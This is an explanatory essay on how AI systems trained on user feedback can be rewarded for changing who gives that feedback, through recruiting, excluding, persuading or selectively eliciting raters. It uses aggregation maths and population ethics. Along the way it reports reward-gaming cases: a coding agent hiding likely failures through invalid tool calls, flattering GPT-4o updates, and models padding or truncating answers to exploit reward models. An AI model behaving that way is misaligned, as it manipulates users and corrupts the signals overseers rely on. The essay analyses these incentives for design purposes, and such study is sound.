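# Incentives for AI systems to change who gives feedback and how many people do

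## What does it mean for an AI system to change who gives it feedback?

Developers train many AI systems on users' reactions. Chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, programmers accept or dismiss the code an assistant proposes, and viewers finish a recommended video or swipe it away. Software turns these reactions into scores, and training adjusts the system to raise later scores. Usually this makes the system more useful to the people giving the feedback, but the overall score also depends on who those people are. It can rise because the system serves the same people better, because new users who like it have joined, or because its harshest critics have left.

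Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the problem for a recommender system that developers evaluate by how well it predicts clicks. The system can score higher by getting better at prediction, or by changing who uses it so that the remaining users are easier to predict.

### From reactions to a training signal

An AI system learning a game can be rewarded for winning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no such formula exists for a good answer to a question, which should be accurate, honest about uncertainty, and an appropriate length. So developers collect human judgements and train on those, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

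Suppose a news app picks ten stories for each reader every morning. It could ask the reader to rate the day's selection, say from one to five stars. It could show two selections side by side and ask which the reader prefers. Or it could ask nothing and record which stories the reader opens and whether they come back the next day.

User behaviour is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model this difficulty as Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if a response pleases the user, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it (for example, by copying it), and the log shows a positive signal Y only when both are 1. A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for a copy. The second explanation is more likely for some responses than for others. People often copy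 a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

A human verdict on every output would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model: a second model that predicts how people would score an output. For pairwise choices a common form is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a number r and predicts that a person will prefer output A to output B with probability

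1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two outputs have the same r, the predicted probability that people choose the first is one half. If the first output's r is one point higher, that probability is about 73%. Training raises the r of outputs that people chose and lowers the r of those they rejected, until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The developers then train the main system to produce outputs with a high r.

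A reward model estimates what particular people preferred on particular occasions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's reward models agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the September 2024 batch it had learned from, but on only 57.2% of those in October's batch, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate can also fail under optimization pressure. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the twelfth chat model's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but in live use the average engagement of active users fell by 2.9%.

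Some developers use people's reactions directly as the reward, without a reward model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe doing this for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares direct user signals with a reward model in live tests of a deployed video recommender. Both methods increased watch time, with direct signals raising it slightly more (0.610%) than the reward model (0.537%).

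Either way, the last step is to update the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The developers then release the new version to users, whose reactions supply the next batch of data. At Meta, a full cycle took weeks or months. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours, according to Jackson and colleagues.

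Because of this loop, who uses the system affects training, and each version helps determine who stays to give feedback on the next.

### Evaluators, pools and aggregation rules

An evaluator is a person whose rating, choice or behaviour becomes a score for the system, whether or not the person knows it. For example, a reader who opens a story is an evaluator if the news app trains on clicks, but not if the app trains only on star ratings and the reader never leaves one.

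The pool is the set of evaluators whose scores count in a given period. It is usually smaller than the set of users, and much smaller than the set of people who might become users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between an app's existing users and all its potential users, because the app's predictions can change either group and what developers learn from one group may not hold for the other.

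The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the pool's scores into one number for the system to maximise, such as a sum or an average. An average depends on whom it includes. Nie and colleagues judged each new chat model by two averages. Their "breadth" measure averages over everyone whom the test assigned to a model, including people who never turned up. Their "depth" measure averages only over people who showed some engagement. A light user who quits altogether counts as a zero in the breadth measure but is left out of the depth measure.

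Developers may also adopt an aggregation rule without noticing. A reward model fitted in the ordinary way to everybody's comparisons weights each comparison equally, so a reader who makes a hundred comparisons has a hundred times the influence of a reader who makes one. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. It adds that when a model is trained on pairwise choices, the favoured response may similarly depend on who annotates which pairs.

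### Four changes to the pool, and one to the occasions

The news app can end up with a different pool in four ways.

- Recruiting brings new people into the pool. The app runs football transfer gossip that spreads on social media, and thousands of fans install it and leave five stars.
- Retaining keeps people in the pool. The app ends each morning's selection on an unfinished serial, and readers who had meant to delete it come back the next day.
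- Excluding causes people to leave or fall silent. The app shows its most critical readers stories they cannot stand, and they stop opening it.
- Reshaping changes the mix of types within the pool. The app favours furious commentary, and after a year the headcount is the same but partisans outnumber moderates.

Reshaping usually happens through the other three. Krueger and colleagues give nearly the same example: a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates. This self-selection can register as improved performance in a recommender system.

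In selective elicitation, the system affects which interactions produce a counted score, without changing the people who give feedback. For example, the news app might ask for a star rating only on mornings when the reader has just finished a long article. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a real case involving a coding agent retrained on live user responses. The agent calls tools to do things like read a file, and the developers at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers stopped this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

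Feedback can also be uneven when the system does nothing to change who gives it. Nie and colleagues found that users often didn't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but waited for the concrete answer or the friendly goodbye at the end of the chat. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions, even when a question would have helped the user more.

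Selective elicitation becomes exclusion when the system never asks some people for feedback. If the news app counts only star ratings and never asks a particular reader for one, that reader is no longer in the feedback pool, even though they still use the app.

### Persuasion and forgery

An AI system can also raise its score in two ways that don't change who the evaluators are. One is to change what a given person thinks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores the exposure at −100, but once it has converted him, he scores more of it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.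 Bob is the only evaluator throughout. In the news app, persuasion turns a moderate reader into a partisan one, whereas reshaping the pool replaces the moderate reader with a different, partisan one.

The other way is to forge feedback from people who do not exist. If a person or program registers ten thousand fake accounts on the news app and has them all leave five stars, the score rises but the pool does not grow, because only real people count as part of it. The football fans were an easy way to raise the rating, but they were real people who liked the football.

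Statisticians call a change in who the users are a covariate shift, and a change in what a given user likes a concept shift. Krueger and colleagues could track the two separately because they built a simulated news recommender and knew the interests of every type of user. Even in that simulation, a single recommendation contributes to both shifts. When the recommender puts a story at the top, the reader becomes more interested in that topic and also more or less likely to return.

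Outside a simulation, it is harder to distinguish changing who gives feedback from changing the views of the people who give it. An inflammatory front page may drive away some moderates and harden the views of others, and total clicks will not show how much of the rise came from each. Tracking individual readers helps, but it doesn't settle the case of a reader who stayed only because the app changed her mind, since she was both persuaded and retained. It can also be unclear whether feedback is forged, such as when one reader has three accounts or when software reads and rates the news on its owner's behalf.

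It is also hard to say which influence is objectionable. Carroll and colleagues show that one can keep the mathematics of Bob's case, replace the conspiracy theories with a different story, and end up with influence that seems welcome, so the formal description alone is not enough to judge the influence. The same problem arises when an app changes the pool of people who give it feedback. Its log looks the same whether a reader left because the app hounded her out or because it had taught her all she wanted to know.

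### An incentive is not an intention

Krueger and colleagues define a learner as having an incentive to behave in some way when behaving that way can increase its performance. The word doesn't imply that the system is scheming. The incentive follows from how the learner is scored, so one could identify it before building anything. By this definition, a recommender that developers score on prediction has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. Whether it ever does so depends on how the developers train it. For years, the news app might have an incentive to lose its critics and never act on it. Its critics might also leave when the app gains nothing from their leaving.

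### When is a higher score evidence of better service?

A change in the pool is often harmless, and often a good sign. If the news app improves, readers recommend it to friends, who install it. If it adds a Spanish edition, Spanish speakers join. An app can hardly avoid such changes if people know about it. Krueger and colleagues say that shifts of this kind are not inherently bad, and give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, so the system changes its own data in the way its makers hoped.

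So one cannot treat every change in the pool as a fault. What is needed is a way to tell how much of a higher score reflects better service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, supply a useful piece of bookkeeping. Let φ be the old model and θ the new one, let D(φ) and D(θ) be the data that arise once each is in use, and let Risk be the average error of a model on given data, so that lower is better. Then

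Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by construction, but it is useful because it separates two ways of doing well. The first term on the right measures how the new model does in the old conditions, and the paper calls improvement there "learning". The bracket is the part due to the change in conditions, and the paper calls this part "steering". For the news app, learning means that yesterday's readers would be happier with today's selection. Steering covers everything that comes from having different readers, or the same readers with different tastes, so it includes persuasion as well as changes to the pool of readers.

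Steering can raise a score honestly, as when the Spanish edition brings in new readers who get something they value. Learning is hard to measure, because readers who have left no longer rate anything. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) reports that as people discovered the limits of one such assistant, some dropped out, while others gave in and adapted to it, which made helpful interactions more likely. Using the rate of helpful interactions to measure the assistant would therefore have credited it for changes its users made.

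Keeping the same people doesn't guarantee a trustworthy score either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users' judgment. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. People can approve of a response that serves them badly, which is enough to explain this failure without any change in who gave feedback.

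A higher score is most informative when the same people give it on the same sorts of occasion, and when there is independent reason to think that their approval tracks what is good for them. Once the pool of people has changed, one also has to find out who joined and who left, which the score doesn't show. The size of the possible error depends on how the ratings are combined. For example, when a reader who always gives two stars deletes a news app, the sum of the app's stars falls, but its average rises if it was above two.

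## What does each way of combining scores reward?

Whether a system gains or loses when someone joins or leaves depends on that person's score and on the aggregation rule. Including someone raises a sum if their score is above zero, and raises an average if their score is above the average of everyone else's. The effect is harder to work out for caps, medians and minimums.

### Sums and averages

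Suppose the news app has five readers, who score it +2, +1, +1, 0 and −2. The sum of their scores is 2 and the average is 0.4. If a sixth reader installs the app and scores it +0.3, the sum rises to 2.3 but the average falls to 0.38. If instead the reader who gave −2 leaves, the sum rises to 4 and the average rises to 1.0.

Now take any pool of n people with sum S and average A. When a person with score s joins, the sum becomes S + s and the average becomes

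A + (s − A) / (n + 1).

So the sum rises if s is above zero, and the average rises if s is above A. When a member with score s leaves, the sum becomes S − s and the average becomes

A + (A − s) / (n − 1).

The sum rises if s was below zero, and the average rises if s was below A.

Keeping a reader who was about to leave has the same effect as recruiting one, since either way the app has one more reader than it otherwise would. If the reader who scores 0 leaves, the sum stays the same but the average rises to 0.5. She has no complaint about the app, but her score is lower than most of the others.

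When one reader replaces another and the headcount stays the same, the sum and the average move in the same direction. This may be why people often treat them as interchangeable. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on testing search engines and recommender systems, gets the sum from the average by dropping the division by headcount. This is valid because such tests compare systems on the same population. Voting theory makes a similar assumption. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* fixes a list of n voters before it introduces any rule. If a system can add people to the list or remove them, the sum and the average can move in opposite directions.

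The sum and the average also differ in when losing readers stops helping. Losing readers can raise the sum only while someone is below zero, but it can raise the average until all the remaining scores are equal. After the reader at −2 has gone and the average is 1.0, losing the reader at 0 lifts it to 1.33. Losing the two readers at +1 then lifts it to 1.5 and finally to 2, the highest average possible, when the app has one reader left.

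Pool size matters too. One departure at −2 adds 2 to the sum in a pool of any size, but in a pool of a million people averaging 0.4 it lifts the average by about 0.0000024. An average therefore gives almost no reward for driving off a single critic of a large app. It can still give a large one for driving off a whole type of critic. If a tenth of the million score −2 and all of them leave, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.67. (For uneven response in general, the size of the shift depends on the covariance between people's scores and their chances of responding.)

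Researchers have trained language models on summed scores, with one score per reasoning step instead of one per person. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on mathematics problems using a reward model that scored each step of an answer. When they summed the step rewards, the model learned to write many high-scoring steps that discussed the problem without solving it. Training collapsed by the 25th update, and by the 80th the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a related failure in a trillion-parameter model. The training loss gave longer responses more credit, and responses grew longer regardless of how hard the problem was. Doubling the maximum length nearly doubled the average response length but brought little extra reward.

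These results show that a learner can find the "more terms" strategy quickly when extra terms are easy to add. A model can write another step at any time, but adding another reader is harder, so we shouldn't expect it to find the strategy as quickly with a pool of people.

### The zero point

Adding 3 to every reader's score changes the five scores to 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 without changing anyone's opinion. If the least satisfied reader leaves, the average still rises, from 3.4 to 4.0, but the sum now falls, from 17 to 16.

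This happens because a newcomer raises the sum only if they score above zero, and the relabelling moved zero. On the original scale, that threshold fell from 0 to −3, and nobody scores that low, so any newcomer now raises the sum. A newcomer raises the average only if they score above the current average, and adding 3 to everyone's score doesn't change who does.

An app that adds up its ratings of one to five stars therefore gains from every rating, even one star from someone who hates it. When every score is negative, the app gains from losing raters instead. For example, subtracting 3 from each of the original scores gives −1, −2, −2, −3 and −5, which add up to −13. That sum rises if any of the readers leaves, even the app's biggest fan. A help desk that managers judge by its total number of complaints has the same incentive, because it can reduce complaints by losing customers.

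Reinforcement learning researchers found this problem in agents that can end their own task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert and get more reward for steps that look like the expert's. The agent gets no reward after the task ends, so the end state has an implicit score of zero. If every step has a positive reward, the agent gains by delaying the end.

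The smallest example in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) has a start, a midpoint and a goal, and the expert goes straight through. Moving from start to midpoint earns about 0.3, reaching the goal earns about 0.48, and stepping back earns about nothing. Each later reward shrinks by 1% per step. The expert's route is worth about 0.77, while a route that doubles back once before reaching the goal is worth about 1.06, so the agent gains by doubling back. The paper calls this survival bias. If every step earns a negative reward, the agent gains by finishing early, even when the expert would have carried on, which the paper calls termination bias.

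Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a value for the end state instead of leaving it at zero. A developer who sums feedback faces the same choice about people who have left. These people contribute zero unless the developer chooses another value, and whether zero is a good or bad score depends on the labels.

Subtracting something from every term can also create a bad incentive. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the model's other answers from each step's reward. If two answers had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. The model learned to put its whole answer into a single very long step.

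Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between two outputs' rewards, so adding 3 to every reward changes no prediction, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with enough comparisons, the estimate converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant. A developer who sums such rewards over readers has to choose the constant, and that choice determines which readers' departure would raise the sum. Averaging avoids this problem if the same constant applies to every reader. If the developer fits a separate model to each reader, each model has its own arbitrary constant, so which readers fall below the average is also arbitrary.

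### Caps and fixed denominators

Developers sometimes bound a score to stop a system from chasing ever higher numbers. The effect on the pool depends on what they bound.

Designers can cap what each person contributes. If no reader can count for more than +1, the reader at +2 counts as +1, and pleasing her further does not raise the sum. Once every reader is at the cap, the system can raise the sum only by adding readers, since five give 5 and six give 6. A cap meant to restrain the system can therefore shift its effort from serving readers to recruiting them. An average with the same cap cannot exceed 1, so once every reader is at the cap, adding more does not raise it. A floor on each score weakens the reward for excluding unhappy readers. If no reader can count for less than −1, losing the reader at −2 adds 1 to the sum instead of 2.

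Suppose the total is capped, so that any sum above 3 counts as 3. If scores are certain, neither a new reader nor a happier one adds anything once the total reaches 3. But turnout is rarely certain. Suppose each contented reader gives +1 on days when they open the app, and each opens it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With three such readers, the chance of reaching 3 is 51%. A fourth raises it to 82%, a fifth to 94% and a sixth to 98%. The expected gain from one more reader is 0.8 times the chance that the others total less than 3, which shrinks with each of these additions but never reaches zero. The system will therefore stop recruiting at some point if recruiting has a downside for the system, but otherwise it always gains a little by continuing.

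Finally, they can fix the denominator. For example, the app could always divide by five, the number of readers it started with, even if fewer still rate it. They then have to choose a score, d, to count for each silent reader. When a reader who would have given a score of s falls silent, the result changes by (d − s)/5, so the system gains by silencing anyone who would score it below d.

- If silence counts as 0, losing the reader at −2 lifts the result from 0.4 to 0.8.
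- If silence counts as −2, the bottom of the scale, nobody's silence can raise the result.
- If silence counts as the average of those who still respond, the result is the ordinary average again, and losing the reader at −2 lifts it to 1.0.
- If silence counts as the reader's last score, her leaving changes nothing by itself, but the system can gain by losing her just after an unusually good day.

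Giving people who don't respond the lowest possible score removes the reward for excluding people, but it strongly rewards keeping them. A reader who leaves because the app has taught her all she wanted to know lowers the score as much as one who leaves in disgust. The "breadth" measure that Nie and colleagues used at Meta works this way. It counts absent users as zero, and engagement can't be negative, so losing a user could never improve the measure.

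The effect of recruiting also depends on whether the developers fix the number they divide by or the list of people whose scores count. If they always divide by five but still add in newcomers' scores, the result is a sum divided by five, so recruiting helps exactly when it would help with a sum. If they count only the five original readers' scores, recruits make no difference.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, described a hypothetical powerful agent that learns a model of each person, uses the models to score possible futures from 0 to 1, and maximises the average score. The average covers a fixed list of the people alive when the agent starts work, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. If people dropped off the list when they died, the agent could raise the average by causing the deaths of people with low scores. Hibbard therefore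 kept the dead on the list with a score of 0, the lowest possible.

Some training methods for language models use a denominator that the model controls, the length of its answer, and the effects have been measured. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined GRPO, which compares several answers to one question and divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. A longer wrong answer therefore receives a weaker correction per word, so training favours long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second adjustment, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. GSPO, a newer method, also divides by length, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this pushes a model towards shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low.

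### The median and the minimum

The median is the middle score, or the midpoint of the middle two. For the five readers it is +1, and it stays there if the reader at −2 leaves or if a newcomer joins at +1, +2 or +50. A newcomer at +0.3 lowers it to 0.65. Under a median, a system often gains nothing by driving off one critic, but it can gain by driving off several. If the readers at −2 and 0 and one of those at +1 all leave, the median rises to 1.5. The system also has little reason to serve people far from the middle, because the score of −2 could fall to −10 or rise to 0 without changing the result.

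The minimum is the lowest score, here −2. No recruit can raise it, and a recruit who scores below −2 lowers it. Losing the least satisfied reader raises it from −2 to 0, so of all the rules, this one most favours excluding one particular person. Hibbard considered the minimum out of concern for the worst off, as a reading of the political philosopher John Rawls, but found two difficulties. If nothing satisfied one person, their score would keep the minimum low whatever the agent did. And if the person with the lowest score were about to die, counting the death as 0 would leave the agent almost nothing to improve, while dropping the person from the calculation could reward the agent for the death. He settled on an average that gives extra weight to gains at low scores.

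Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with the sum as ways to combine the scores of reasoning steps. With the minimum, an answer gets the score of its worst step, so adding good steps can't raise it. Training stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the model's benchmark average reached 49.3. At about update 270, the model began to score well in another way, by replying with "Thank you" or nothing at all. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which scored such steps highly without information about whether anything would follow. The minimum didn't prevent this because an answer with one well-rated step has no worse step to lower its score.

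The table applies each rule to the five readers. The last column gives the scores at which one newcomer would leave the result unchanged.

| Rule | Now | Reader at +0.3 joins | Reader at −2 leaves | Newcomer changes nothing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sum, each person capped at +1 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum, total capped at 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 |
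| Original five only, silence counts as 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | any score |
| Median | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | +1 or above |
| Minimum | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 or above |

### Why no ordinary rule ignores every newcomer

A short argument shows that no rule in a large class can reward an AI system for serving people better without also giving it an incentive to influence who joins.

Under some rules, including the sum and the average, the aggregate rises whenever one member's score rises and nothing else changes. For any given pool, such a rule has at most one neutral level, meaning a score at which a newcomer leaves the aggregate unchanged.

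To see why, suppose there were two neutral levels, a and b, with b higher. Adding a newcomer at either level would leave the pool's aggregate unchanged, so the two enlarged pools would have equal aggregates. But these pools differ only in the newcomer's score, so the one with the newcomer at b must have the higher aggregate, which is a contradiction.

So under any such rule, some additions change the combined score. A rule may have no neutral level within the range of possible scores. For example, if an app sums ratings of one to five stars, every newcomer raises the total. The neutral level can also move as the pool changes. For the average, it is 0.4 with all five readers and 1.0 once the reader at −2 has left, so a newcomer at +0.7 would raise the average before that reader left and lower it afterwards.

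The argument comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Broome (2005) used it in *Should We Value Population?* against the common intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad across a wide range of possible lives. He argued that if neutral means "equally good", only one level of wellbeing can be neutral, because the world is better if the same extra person has a better life.

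The proof also shows that if a rule is indifferent to who joins over some range of scores, it is indifferent to how well the system serves the newcomer over that range. If the rule is indifferent to adding a newcomer at a and to adding the same newcomer at b, it must also be indifferent to raising that person from a to b. For the five readers, the median does not change when a newcomer joins at +1 or above, so it gives no reward for making that newcomer happier. The minimum does not change when anyone joins at −2 or above, and it rewards only service to the least satisfied. A total that has safely reached its cap does not change with newcomers or improvements.

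Naming a reference pool avoids the result by dropping its premise. The aggregate can still rise strictly with each member's score, but the scores of people outside the pool don't count, so the system gets no reward for treating newcomers well. Hibbard worried about this over the long run, since a list of the people alive today would eventually leave out everyone then living. He suggested that the people on the current list could decide by consensus whom to add. A reference pool also doesn't fully solve the problem of exclusion, because its members can still stop giving feedback, and someone must decide how to count their silence.

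Philosophers can also avoid the problem by saying that two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome considered this and found that it makes neutrality "greedy", because a neutral addition can cancel a harm. Suppose four people are at 5, and a fifth joins at 1, within the neutral range. By assumption the result is no worse. If one of the original four then drops to 4 and the newcomer rises to 4, most people would call that an improvement, so the final outcome is still no worse than the first. Yet it differs from the first only by a harm to one person and a supposedly neutral addition. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition can be defended if interpreted correctly, and Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, show that under plausible conditions the neutral scores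 in such a theory form an interval. A system that maximises a single number cannot treat outcomes as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Total, average and critical-level views

Population ethicists have argued for decades about whether to use the sum or the average, applied to people's lifetime wellbeing instead of ratings. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) call the neutral level the "critical level" and classify theories by its value. For N people with average wellbeing Q, the total view values the population at N × Q, which makes the critical level zero. The average view values it at Q, so the critical level is the current average. A critical-level view values it at N × (Q − α), where the critical level α is a fixed constant.

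The comparison is limited because Broome distinguishes subtracting a person, by which he means that the person never comes to exist, from killing one. When the news app recalculates an aggregate each month from its current readers, the result is the same whether a missing reader never joined or the app drove them out.

The best-known objection to the total view is the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. In the app, a thousand readers at +2 give a sum of 2,000, while a million readers at +0.01 give 10,000. A system that maximises the sum would therefore do better by making the app barely worth opening for the million than by making it much better for the thousand.

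The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives several replies. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and they may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life when by definition it is a good one. The conclusion is also hard to avoid. Adding a second group to a very happy population does not seem to make things worse if the added lives are slightly less good but well worth living and no one else is affected. Evening out wellbeing between the two groups, at a level a little above their combined average, then seems to make things better. Repeating these steps leads to the enormous population with lives barely worth living, so anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the steps. These replies apply only partly to feedback, because they depend on zero marking a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A star rating has no such zero until someone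 works out which rating means that the app does a reader neither good nor harm.

The average view has trouble with misery. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of two people with wellbeing of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2, whose life is not worth living, raises the average and so counts as an improvement. The average can also favour adding a few miserable people over adding many contented ones. Adding one reader at −0.5 to the original five leaves an average of 0.25, while adding ten readers at +0.1 leaves 0.2. *Population Ethics* calls this the sadistic conclusion. (Blackorby and colleagues use the name for a narrower claim about whole populations, which the average view avoids.)

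One reply is to use the average when it is positive and the total otherwise, which blocks the addition at −2. Blackorby and colleagues still reject it because it ranks any number of equally happy people below a single person who is slightly happier.

They also point out that the average view, applied to one period at a time, implies that we should painlessly kill people whose well-being is below average, if nobody else is affected. They answer this by averaging over whole lifetimes across all of history, so that death shortens a life but doesn't remove it from the average. The news app could likewise average over everyone who has ever used it, so that a reader's low score stays in the average after she leaves.

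Even then, an average makes decisions depend on people they don't affect. Blackorby and colleagues imagine a parent choosing between spending resources on a disabled child, which would leave parent and child with wellbeing of 6 and 5, and having a second child instead, which would leave the parent, first child and second child at 6, 0 and 6. If the count includes the ancient mathematician Euclid with a wellbeing of 4, the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. If Euclid's wellbeing was −10, the averages are one third and one half, so the second is better. For the same reason, whether recruiting a particular reader raises the app's average depends on how much readers in another country like the app.

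A critical-level view removes that dependence by measuring everyone against the constant α. With α above zero, it also avoids the original repugnant conclusion, since lives below α count against a population. Bykvist (2007) objects that it still implies a milder version, in which a huge population just above α ranks above a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. A more serious objection is that critical-level views imply the sadistic conclusion even in the narrow sense. If α is 30, adding one person at −30 contributes −60, while adding four people at 10 contributes −80, so adding the one miserable life ranks above adding four lives worth living.

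Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback. They reply that adding people below α is already bad under the theory, so enough such additions should be expected to outweigh a smaller population's misery. They add that the problem has no practical effect when some available option has an average above α, because that option or a better one then ranks highest.

Choosing α amounts to relabelling the scores, because the aggregation rule subtracts α from each one. With α at 0.5, adding the newcomer at +0.3 now lowers the sum, and so does keeping the reader at 0. With α at 3, the one-to-five star scale becomes the original scale from −2 to +2. The philosophical debate is useful here because people in it have to defend their choice of zero, which app developers can make without noticing when they number the stars.

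Blackorby and colleagues prove that no theory meeting their basic conditions can do all of the following: ignore the wellbeing of people whom a choice doesn't affect, never favour adding lives not worth living, and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies such results to the objectives developers give AI systems. A programmer who writes a formula for total or average wellbeing into an objective also builds in its unwelcome conclusions.

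## When does a learning system act on the incentive?

The formulas for sums, averages and other rules show when a change in the pool would raise the score, but not whether a system in training will discover this or act on it. Krueger and colleagues use three terms to separate these questions.

- An incentive is "present" to the extent that a behaviour would improve performance.
- It is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would take up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is "hidden".
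- The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

The click-predicting recommender's incentive to drive away hard-to-predict users can stay hidden if nothing in training connects its recommendations with who uses the system later. Even if training reveals the incentive, the system may not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or because the system gains more from changing people's interests or predicting better.

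Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. For example, a model would score higher on its final test if it had memorised the answers, but researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test questions out of training.

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is absent. A recommender that has never driven anyone away may start to do so after its developers change the training method, even if they don't change the score. Krueger and colleagues were interested in this possibility for auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. A news app causes such a shift if its front page drives readers away. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, its data have also shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

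### Why the learner's horizon matters

The benefit of changing the pool usually comes later. Suppose the news app maximises its average score, and its five readers again score it +2, +1, +1, 0 and −2. An ordinary selection of stories earns an average of 0.4 every morning. A selection that repels the reader who gives −2 also disappoints one of the readers who gives +1, who scores it 0 that day, so the average falls to 0.2. The reader who gives −2 then leaves, the disappointed reader goes back to giving +1, and the average from the next day on is 1.0.

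A myopic learner is trained only on the immediate result of each action. The repellent selection is worth 0.2 to it and the ordinary one 0.4, so training favours the ordinary one. A long-horizon learner also counts later rewards, usually multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If it counts one further day, the repellent selection is worth 0.2 + 1.0γ and the ordinary one 0.4 + 0.4γ, so repelling the critic is worth more whenever γ is above one third. The myopic learner is the case where γ is 0.

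Myopia removes the reward for the later gain, but a myopic learner can still drive the critic away. If the repellent stories had scored 0.5 on the day, it would have chosen them too, and the critic would have left.

### Finding an incentive with a diagram

One can check for such an incentive before training anything, by drawing a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with one node for the system's decision, one or more for the utility it maximises, and others for the relevant facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. A small diagram for the news app has the path

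selection of stories → pool → score

and a second arrow straight from the selection to the score, because readers like some selections more than others.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X by a thought experiment. Take a decision rule that is optimal for the system. Now let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, while d affects nothing else. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal rule, this changes the expected utility:

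E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

For the news app, this means keeping this morning's stories but replacing its readers with those it would have had after a different selection. If the expected score changes, the app has an incentive to control its pool of readers.

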